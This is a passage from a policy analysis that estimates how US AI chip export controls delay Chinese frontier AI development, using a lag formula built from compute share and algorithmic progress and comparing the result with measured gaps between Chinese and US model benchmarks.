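The Soviet Union faced a longer embargo on a technology closer to AI chips. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee, CoCom, which restricted sales of advanced computers to communist countries. The Soviet government was willing to pay. By most Western estimates, it spent well over a tenth of its output on defence. It also ran a large programme to steal and smuggle Western technology, and could assign its best engineers to any project it chose.

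That was enough to get individual machines. In 1983 customs officers in Sweden and West Germany seized parts of an American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union, but other shipments got through. Soviet engineers also built their own supercomputers for the military. The Elbrus-2, used in missile defence and nuclear weapons research, entered use in the mid-1980s with a lower peak speed than the American Cray-1 of 1976. By 1985 Cray was selling a machine about twelve times as fast as the Cray-1.

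Soviet computing in general lagged further behind. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had moved on to its next series. Soviet industry never produced enough reliable computers, disks or software for the wider economy. The state could supply a few important projects, but it couldn't buy or copy enough computing for everyone else.

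Historians can't easily tell how much of this lag came from the embargo and how much from the planned economy. Soviet factories had little incentive to serve customers, and copying committed engineers to designs that were already old. The case shows that a state can be willing to pay and still fall behind, but it doesn't show that CoCom caused the lag. China has far stronger engineers and companies in computing than the Soviet Union had, so the Soviet record is a poor guide to how far China will fall behind.

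Frontier AI partly resembles both Soviet experiences. A training run is a single project that a state can prioritise, like missile defence, but it needs hardware on a scale that Soviet planners never managed to supply.

### The argument for absorption and the reply to it

The absorption view doesn't require China to match total American spending, because one laboratory with one large cluster may be enough to stay near the frontier. The $28 billion bill is a tiny share of the Chinese economy, part of it stays in the country, and the state can avoid it by pooling existing chips. High prices should also attract new smugglers over time. At November's prices, anyone who got 100 B300 servers into China would earn more than $200 million over the US price, enough to pay for many front companies and bribes. Russia, with an economy about a tenth the size of China's, raised its missile output despite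 controls that cover far more goods than the chip controls do.

The reply is that Beijing can find the money, but smuggling capacity failed to keep up with demand between April and November, even though smugglers had a strong incentive to expand it. Higher offers would also attract more fraud and more attention from investigators. The Russian case mostly concerns goods that a rival can buy in small numbers from a country outside the controls.

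Evidence from late 2026 suggests the reply is stronger for buying chips, but this depends on enforcement staying tight. If smugglers find new routes and the premium falls back to 14 percent, the controls will again do little more than raise the price.

The reply is weaker against pooling, which doesn't require smuggling. Beijing could probably assemble one cluster of 340,000 H100e from chips already in China. To keep up, it would have to repeat this at a larger scale. If the cluster had to double every year while China's stock grew by half, it would take up 19 percent of the stock at first, 25 percent a year later, and 45 percent after three years. Each increase would leave a smaller share of the chips for the experiments researchers use to decide what to train next, and for serving the customers whose payments fund the companies.

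## Turning a compute shortfall into months of delay

A Chinese developer with a quarter of its strongest American competitor's compute will need less than four times as long to reach the same capability, because its own supply keeps growing and better algorithms keep reducing the compute required. A short formula can account for both effects.

### The lag formula

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method gets the same result from half the arithmetic, a developer who adopts it doubles its effective compute. If the leader's physical compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *a*, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *ga* each year.

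Suppose the rival always has a share *s* of the leader's compute and both know the same algorithms. When the leader first reaches some capability, the rival has only *s* times the effective compute it needs. After *L* years its effective compute has grown by (ga)^L, so it gets there when s × (ga)^L = 1. Solving for *L* gives the lag in years:

L = ln(1/s) / ln(ga)

In the earlier example, compute doubled every year and a rival with a quarter as much trailed by two years. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, *ga* is 12 and that lag falls to less than seven months.

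The rival may learn about new algorithms late. If it uses the methods that the leader had *d* years ago, its efficiency is lower by a factor of a^d, and the lag becomes

L = (ln(1/s) + d ln a) / ln(ga)

If *g* = 4 and *a* = 6, which are reasonable values for 2026, a quarter share of the compute delays the rival by 5.2 months. A six-month wait for new methods adds 3.4 months, for a total of 8.6. The wait adds less than six months because the rival's stock of chips grows in the meantime.

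The effect of a control is the difference between two lags. If the control cuts the rival's share from s₀ to s₁, then

delay = ln(s₀/s₁) / ln(ga)

The term with *d* drops out, as long as the control doesn't change how fast methods spread. Suppose the rival has a quarter of the leader's compute with the control and would have had half without it. The control then causes 2.6 of the 8.6 months. Attributing the whole lag to the control would overstate its effect more than threefold.

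The formula also gives the cut in compute needed for a chosen delay. To delay the rival by a year, the control has to reduce the rival's compute to 1/*ga* of what it would otherwise be. With these values that is one twenty-fourth, a much larger cut than a leaky control is likely to achieve.

### When the lag grows

With a constant share, the rival's shortfall can widen from one million chips to ten million without adding a day to the lag.

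The lag grows if the share falls. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the rival's only threefold, while efficiency improves sixfold for both. The rival approaches any fixed target at its own pace, so its growth factor, g_R, belongs in the denominator:

lag added per year = ln(g/g_R) / ln(g_R × a)

A rival that starts with a quarter of the leader's compute has about a tenth after three years, and its lag grows from 5.8 months to 9.3, an increase of 1.2 months a year.

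The lag in months can also shrink while the rival's share of effective compute stays the same. If *ga* rises from 12 to 40, a rival with a quarter of the leader's effective compute is 4.5 months behind instead of 6.7, because the leader now makes more progress each month. A government that worries about how capable its rival's models are compared with its own should watch the ratio of effective compute as well as the lag in months.

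### How fast compute grows

Spending growth is the easiest proxy for *g*. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending is only a rough guide to the growth of research and training compute, because it includes chips that serve customers and the amount of computation a dollar buys changes from year to year.

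The final training run seems to have grown much more slowly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model's good trial answers. A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

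GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to outside estimates. Going from there to 10^26 in a little over three years is growth of about 1.6-fold a year. This compares models from two companies and may miss the biggest runs, so the true growth rate could be higher.

An analyst therefore has to match *g* to *s*. A growth factor of 3 or 4 fits if *s* is the rival's share of all research compute, while a factor closer to 1.5 fits if *s* compares the two sides' final training runs. Combining a share of one kind with a growth rate of the other gives a meaningless lag.

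### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

C = k ln F + b

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The models in each of Meta's Llama families share a training recipe, so comparing them gives *k*, which averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

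The estimate is fragile because it depends on three families of four models each. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain a year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also made an estimate using only the models with the best algorithms at each date, whatever their size, and got about ninefold.

Their data allow a check that doesn't require splitting progress between chips and algorithms. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, so *ga* was exp(0.55/0.168), or about 26. Dividing by six, the value of *a*, gives a *g* of 4.4 to 4.5, close to the growth in Anthropic's spending. A rival with a quarter of the compute would trail by 0.168 × ln 4 = 0.23 units, about 40 percent of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, that is a delay of five months.

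Several other estimates of *a* are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: a halving of the required compute every eight months (2.8-fold a year); a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and a threefold gain from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. Gundlach and colleagues started from the price of running models, which falls five- to tenfold a year for a given benchmark score, and removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Their figure therefore describes running a model more than training one.

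Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess of around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Unlike most older estimates, it includes post-training, the work on a model after it has learned to predict text. The post argues that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. This matters for *d* because a rival can copy a published algorithm in weeks but can't download a dataset that a competitor paid experts to write.

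The table shows how much these disagreements change the lag.

| Compute growth *g* | Efficiency growth *a* | Lag with half the compute (months) | Lag with a quarter (months) | Added by a six-month wait for methods (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

So each halving of the rival's compute delays it by roughly two to six months. The logarithm keeps this range fairly narrow, even though nobody knows *a* to within a factor of three. When algorithms drive most of the progress, as Kaplan thinks they have in recent years, waiting for new methods can delay the rival more than losing half its compute.

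Progress may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI published data on how well its base models predict unseen text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed this data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since.

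Putting that sevenfold acceleration straight into the formula would be a mistake. If the error falls in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, it would raise *ga* from 24 to 24^7, or more than four billion. gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. For two years OpenAI had failed to train its base models at a larger scale, and in 2026 it applied two years of research and a much bigger run at almost the same time. If so, the trend lies between the old rate and the new one. Kaplan points out that the series also leaves out reinforcement learning.

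Broader measures show a smaller change. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Raising *a* to 10 or 20 to allow for faster progress shortens the lag for a quarter share by about a month.

### Which uses a shortage cuts first

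The formula treats compute as one quantity, but a developer spreads it over several jobs.

| Use | What it needs | What the developer loses by cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | One large, tightly connected cluster | A smaller or later model |
| Experiments | Mostly small clusters, some large ones | Slower progress in algorithms |
| Synthetic data | Many chips running an existing model | Poorer training data |
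| Reinforcement learning | Chips that generate trial answers, plus a cluster that updates the model | Weaker reasoning and coding |
| Serving users | Chips with fast memory, spread over many sites | Customers and revenue |

The final training run takes a small part of the total compute. A run of 10^26 operations would keep 32,000 H100s busy for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed. Those chips are less than 2 percent of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. Even at the black-market prices of November 2026, enough B300 servers for this run would cost about $3.3 billion, less than half of what Alibaba invests in a quarter.

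Research takes far more compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown, not a measured one, in which a laboratory devotes 64 percent of its compute to capabilities research and 19 percent to customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report such breakdowns. Analysts would need them from Chinese laboratories too.

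Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute spends 10 on its final training run. If a control leaves it with 50 units and it keeps that run at full size, the compute for everything else, including research and serving users, falls from 90 units to 40. If the control leaves it with 25, everything else falls to 15, a cut of more than 80 percent. The flagship model may still come out on time, so its release date is a poor early sign of a shortage.

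A developer short of compute will probably cut service to users first, because it can ration service overnight, as DeepSeek did in 2025, without delaying its next model. The developer loses revenue that would have paid for more chips. Later, service is the easiest use of compute to protect, because the developer can move some users onto Huawei's chips.

The developer cuts experiments next. Outsiders can't see a cancelled experiment, and its effect appears only when a later model turns out worse than it might have been. The final training run is usually cut last. That order changes if the developer loses its only large cluster, for example because of the remote-access rule. It might then have plenty of scattered chips for serving users and running small experiments but no cluster large enough for the final run.

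### Whether researchers can replace chips

China has many excellent AI researchers, so a shortage of experimental compute would matter less if more people, or better ideas, could make up for it. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Let *C* be experimental compute and *H* research labour, each relative to the leader's. If the two have equal weight, research output relative to the leader's is

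R = (½C^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows the result for a developer with a quarter of the leader's experimental compute.

| σ | Research output with twice the labour | With ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 92% | 335% |
| 1 | 71% | 158% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 44% | 49% |
| Close to 0 | 25% | 25% |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 2, doubling the staff nearly makes up for losing three quarters of the compute. If σ is near zero, extra researchers add almost nothing because they don't have the chips to run more experiments.

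Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline, compute and labour were strong substitutes. In the second version, which accounted for experiments near the frontier needing more compute each year, σ was about zero.

The two versions differ in how large an experiment must be to be informative. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments on small models, a laboratory whose compute has grown tenfold can run ten times as many. If an experiment is informative only at close to the size of the next flagship model, and that model has also grown tenfold, the laboratory can run no more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu warn that their measures of research compute and wages were limited, so we can't tell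 from their estimates which version is right.

Newer evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that additional labour, mostly from AI models, had already roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson thinks this rules out the view that compute is already a tight bottleneck, but not the view that it will become one. But Anthropic didn't hold its compute constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli's correction reduces that to less than 50 percent.

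Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With a quarter of the leader's research compute and equal labour, a developer would progress at 54 percent of the leader's speed. It would need about three times the leader's labour to keep up. Chinese companies might manage that with people, but AI models now do a growing part of the research, and they run on chips. If all research labour came from AI and scaled with compute, the developer's speed would fall to 25 percent of the leader's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts the compute that runs AI researchers as a possible bottleneck, separate from the compute for experiments and training. As AI does more of the research, a country's advantage in human researchers loses value.

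Slower research also undermines the rule that a constant share gives a constant lag. This rule assumes that the rival eventually gets the leader's algorithms. If the rival instead had to invent everything itself, at 54 percent of the leader's speed, its efficiency would improve by a factor of 2.6 a year while the leader's improved sixfold. With *g* = 4, the lag would then grow by more than four months every year. At 25 percent of the leader's speed, it would grow by almost nine months a year.

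Larsen and Dean's forecast supports the same conclusion. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a laboratory's compute would postpone an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop of AI improving AI, by a year. Cutting that share from 64 to 15 percent is a little over a fourfold reduction, which gives a delay of five and a half months in the basic lag formula. Their estimate is probably larger because the cut also slows the invention of new methods. Neither number is precise, and their policy would apply to leading laboratories, which have nobody to copy from.

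### Published methods and distillation

A follower can copy ideas that a leader has already tested. Suppose a leading laboratory tests 20 ideas for every one that works. Once it publishes the successful idea, or an employee takes it to another company, a competitor needs only one or two tests to confirm it, which saves about nine tenths of the experimental compute. In effect, *d* limits how far behind a compute shortage can push the follower's algorithms.

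The leading companies know this and share less. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". With *g* = 4 and *a* = 6, raising *d* from six months to twelve adds 3.4 months to the rival's lag. Halving the rival's compute would add less than that.

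Distillation directly reduces the compute a follower needs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of an older language model called BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. In the formula, if distillation cuts the compute needed for a capability by a factor *m*, the lag becomes

L = (ln(1/s) + d ln a − ln m) / ln(ga)

A follower with an eighth of the leader's compute and a six-month wait for methods lags by 11.2 months without distillation and 6.0 months with *m* = 4. With the DistilBERT saving, *m* is about 33 and the calculated lag is minus two months, which is impossible because the follower can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. In that case, the actual lag is the time it takes to get access to the stronger model, collect its answers and train on them.

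DistilBERT is a favourable case because its developers had full access to the teacher model. A Chinese developer that distils an American model usually sees only the model's answers, and the American company may block the developer's accounts. DistilBERT also handled a narrow range of tasks by today's standards. An *m* of 33 is therefore a better guide to what is possible than to what Chinese developers achieve.

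Some estimates measure the follower's advantage as a whole. One is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. It estimates that the training compute needed to match a capability others had already reached fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with threefold in older data that covered only the first stage of training. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thinks the new estimate is too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, but agrees that threefold is too low.

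These catch-up rates can replace *a* in the formula, with *d* set to zero and *m* to one. The rates already include the wait for methods and the savings from distillation, so keeping *d* and *m* at their other values would count both twice. With *g* = 4, a follower with a quarter of the compute would trail by 4.0 months at a 16-fold rate and 3.0 months at a 60-fold rate, compared with 5.2 months at a sixfold rate.

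The same rates are a very poor guide to when China might take the lead. A follower improves quickly because others have already found what works, and that help runs out as it closes the gap. To get ahead, it would have to do the trial and error itself, which takes compute it lacks. Leaky controls can therefore leave a rival only a few months behind for years while still making it unlikely to overtake.

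A follower with small training runs may also gain less from the methods it copies, because some algorithms help more in larger runs (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In an experiment cited by Epoch AI, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If every new method behaved like that, the saving would grow roughly as compute to the power 0.4, and the lag for a given share of the leader's compute would be about 40 percent longer. A rival with a quarter of the leader's compute would be 7.4 months behind instead of 5.2. Most methods depend less on scale than the Transformer, and a rival that keeps its final training run large loses little of the benefit.

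The lag formula stops applying if the rival gets the finished model, because running one copy takes only a few chips (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). If a company releases a model's parameters, or a spy steals them, the rival has the model's capabilities as soon as the file arrives, whatever its share of the world's compute. It still needs large numbers of chips to serve millions of users or to run thousands of copies as researchers.

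## A full estimate, checked against the observed gap

### A first pass

Suppose that Chinese developers have 10 percent as much compute as everyone else, which is roughly what China had on its own soil at the end of 2025. Suppose also that everyone else's compute grows fourfold a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold. The lag is then

12 × ln(10) / ln(4 × 6) = 8.7 months

If only hardware counted, the lag would be 20 months.

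Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about a third of the compute inside China. Without the smuggled chips, the share would fall to 6.7 percent and the lag would grow by 1.5 months, or by 3.5 months if only hardware counts.

### Better inputs for 2026

These inputs are a year out of date, and they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table updates the stock to the end of 2026, using the estimates from the earlier steps.

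| Compute that Chinese developers can use | H100e, end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inside China at the end of 2025 | 1.8 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 0.9 million |
| Licensed H200s that arrived in 2026 | 0.1 million |
| Chips smuggled in during 2026 (half the 2025 pace) | 0.2 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million |
| **Total** | **4.0 million** |

Everyone else had about 17.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Nvidia will add nearly 23 million this year, bringing the total to about 40 million. The share is therefore still 10 percent, but it now includes rented chips. Counted the same way, it was about 16 percent a year earlier. The estimate leaves out the 2026 output of smaller Chinese chipmakers, which would raise the share, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would lower it.

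The growth rate needs a bigger correction. Fourfold growth describes what a leading laboratory spends, but the share compares national stocks, and everyone else's stock grew only about 2.3-fold in 2026. China's grew 1.4-fold. Because the two rates differ, there are now two lags:

backward-looking lag = 12 × ln(10) / ln(2.3 × 6) = 10.5 months

forward-looking lag = 12 × ln(10) / ln(1.4 × 6) = 13 months

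The backward-looking lag is the time since everyone else had as much effective compute as China has now. The forward-looking lag is the time China will need to reach what everyone else has now. They are equal only if China's share is constant.

To estimate the delay that the controls cause, we also need the share China would have had without them. The best clue is that companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China in the six months to May 2026. Suppose a fifth of those chips reflected real demand, that this demand continued at the same rate all year, and that without controls the buyers would have ordered B300s, each worth 3.4 H100s. China would then have received another 4.6 million H100e, most likely diverted from other buyers, since Nvidia was selling nearly everything it could make. China's share would have been 24 percent and its lag about four months shorter. If the buyers had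 wanted only H200s, the lag would have been 1.5 months shorter. If every application had reflected real demand for H200s, it would have been 5.4 months shorter.

So the controls probably delayed China's frontier AI progress by one and a half to five and a half months in 2026. China caused part of that delay by holding up most of the H200s that the US had licensed.

### Three policies for 2027

The leader's compute cancels out when we compare policies, so we only need to estimate China's stock. Each case below starts from the 3 million H100e inside China at the end of 2026 and adds 0.9 million from Huawei in 2027.

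Under current leakage, smuggling continues at half the 2025 pace, and the remote-access rule keeps rentals flat. Under tighter enforcement, smuggling stops and Chinese companies lose all their rented chips. If legal sales reopen, Chinese companies import 900,000 H200s. That is about what the January 2026 rule would have allowed, according to CNAS, and close to the 879,000 chips that Washington licensed. In the last row, rentals also grow to 2.8 million H100e, as IFP projected before the November rule.

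| Case | China's compute, end of 2027 (H100e) | Change in lag (months) | Change if only hardware counts (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current leakage | 5.2 million | – | – |
| Tighter enforcement, remote access closed | 3.9 million | +1.3 | +4.0 |
| Legal sales reopened | 6.1 million | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Legal sales reopened and rentals growing | 7.9 million | −1.9 | −6.1 |

The strictest and loosest cases differ by a factor of two in compute, which changes China's lag by about three months. Rhodium Group's strict and looser scenarios for 2027 differ by the same factor, so they also imply a difference of about three months. The effect stays this small only if China keeps getting the leader's algorithms.

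The national average can also understate the effect on companies that train frontier models. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have done most of their frontier training in Southeast Asia. A developer that lost 60 percent of its training compute when remote access closed would fall about four months further behind, three times the national figure. Reopening H200 sales would help such a developer more than the table suggests, provided Beijing let the chips in and let companies train on them.

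### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. With every input at its central value, the backward-looking lag is 10.5 months.

| Input | Range | Lag (months) | Width of the range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor by which distillation cuts the compute needed | 1 to 4 | 10.5 to 4.2 | 6.3 |
| China's share of compute | 5% to 20% | 13.7 to 7.4 | 6.3 |
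| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 10 | 14.3 to 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Wait for the leader's new methods | 0 to 6 months | 10.5 to 14.6 | 4.1 |
| Yearly growth of everyone else's compute | 1.5 to 4 | 12.6 to 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Chips smuggled through 2025 | 0.29 to 1.6 million H100e | 10.7 to 9.4 | 1.3 |

The number of smuggled chips gets most of the press coverage but affects the lag least. Going from one end of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for that number to the other changes the lag by little more than a month.

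The range for China's share is wide mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide the compute. If China's strongest laboratory controls a quarter of the 4 million H100e and the strongest American one controls an eighth of the 40 million, the Chinese laboratory has 20 percent as much compute as its rival. If the two fractions were swapped, it would have 5 percent. A reliable figure for the compute of one leading Chinese laboratory would therefore improve the estimate more than another year of smuggling investigations.

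### The measured gap

All these lags come from a formula. The alternative is to test Chinese and American models and see how far apart they are.

Epoch AI measures the gap with its capabilities index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the leading US model was no better. The largest gap was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch AI has since made a similar comparison for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones aren't.

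The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro by combining results from 16 benchmarks, some of which aren't public. In a later report, CAISI (2026) judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it chose its test suite for the DeepSeek evaluation before seeing the results.

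Independent analysts have also published figures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured in human working time.

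| Source | Models compared with the frontier | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About 7 |
| Mozilla | Open models, September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 2.1 |
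| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3.1 |

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found an even smaller gap. It concluded that the difference between the best U.S. and Chinese models had largely closed, according to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. In CAISI's comparison, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on a mathematics contest, but scores that close to the maximum can't show how far apart two models are. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Over CAISI's whole suite, GPT-5.5's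 odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

Private tests also reveal when developers have tuned their models to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used eight private and nine public benchmarks. Open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

New benchmarks can reveal a gap between models that seemed to have closed, so SemiAnalysis compares models only on tests from their own era. DeepSeek V3 had practically caught up with GPT-4o by December 2024, with a composite score of 94.1 against 95.5, but those tests would soon be too easy for the newest models.

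The measured gap also depends on the rule for calling two models equal. In its open-weight comparison, Epoch AI counts a model as caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5 percent of simulated repetitions of the scoring. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the gap from four months to six. The average difference was 8 points on an index that rises by 14 points a year at the frontier, or about seven months of progress. A lenient rule probably also explains why Epoch AI found an average gap of three months for open-weight models between 2023 and late 2025, but seven months for Chinese models over nearly the same period.

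The July release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 lets us compare several methods on a single model. Most of the figures come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blogger's analysis from the week of the release.

| Method | Kimi K3's gap (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, nearest US models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| The same index, fitted trend lines | 2.9 |
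| Progress Index, from Raschka | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI's index, nearest US models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI's index, fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forecast time for Chinese models to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 |

The low figures at the top are partly due to what the Intelligence Index measures. By scaling01's count, short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58 percent of it. Epoch AI's index gives more credit for benchmarks estimated to be harder.

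The last row is a forward-looking lag, and the others are backward-looking. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much the two can differ. When Moonshot released its weights, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the first open-weight model to beat Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 148 days earlier. A policymaker who asks how long the United States can expect to keep a new capability to itself needs the forward-looking lag, which here is 148 days.

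The estimated gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 to 93 days without any change in the model, because the gap lengthens by a day every day until the next release. China therefore looks closer just after one of its launches than just before the next.

Stanford's finding is the hardest to convert into months. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page says that in March 2026 the top US model had 1,503 points and led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent. The points seem to be chess-style ratings, calculated from users' votes between two models' answers. If so, the percentage means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6 percent without changing any predicted vote. On such a scale, the lead of about 40 points means that users would prefer the US model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Many users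 ask questions that both models answer well, so the votes are a weak measure of performance on the difficult tasks that matter most for frontier research.

The gap also depends on the skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in computer security. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on cyber in a joint British and American test, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. However, CAISI warns that Kimi K3's result rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

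The private tests are the best comparison for the formula, because general progress in compute and algorithms should show up on tests that developers haven't practised for. On those tests, the gap is roughly 8 to 10 months for the open models and 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Forecasts of the gap disagree even more than measurements of it. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. scaling01 projects that open models will catch up in late 2027 based on the Intelligence Index, but projects no catch-up based on Epoch AI's index. None of these forecasts accounts for the November 2026 rule.

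### What Chinese developers say about shortages

The first detailed statements about the new rule came from Tencent and Alibaba, which reported quarterly results two and three days after Washington announced it.

*Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no impact on the cloud business, because it mainly runs finished models and needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer, adding, "It sets everyone back in China." According to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026), Lau said the company faced limits on both its own chips and rented ones, but that its computing efficiency was improving quickly every year.

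Tencent's finances support Lau's account of a shortage. 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, reports that the company went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash to 13.7 billion of net debt in one quarter, largely to buy compute. Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without about 86 billion yuan of advance payments. After the rule, some of its prepaid compute contracts ended. Tencent is unlikely to have spent so much on securing supply beforehand if it had only been complaining for effect.

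Alibaba was vaguer. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was "too early at this stage" to know how the rule would affect the company's Qwen models. Wu also said that chips from Alibaba's T-Head division could already support training of very large models, but Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it benefits if investors believe this. Wu expects T-Head's production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028, and even good chips don't help much until the company has enough of them.

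Executives have reasons both to overstate and to understate the effect of the controls. Blaming Washington excuses a late model and strengthens the case for looser controls, while telling investors that Chinese chips are good enough protects the share price and pleases Beijing. Statements that hurt the speaker's interests are the most credible, and Lau's admission about Hunyuan is one of them, since it tells customers to expect a later product. Mitchell's reassurance about the cloud did Tencent no harm, but it fits other evidence that Chinese chips have worked better for serving users than for training.

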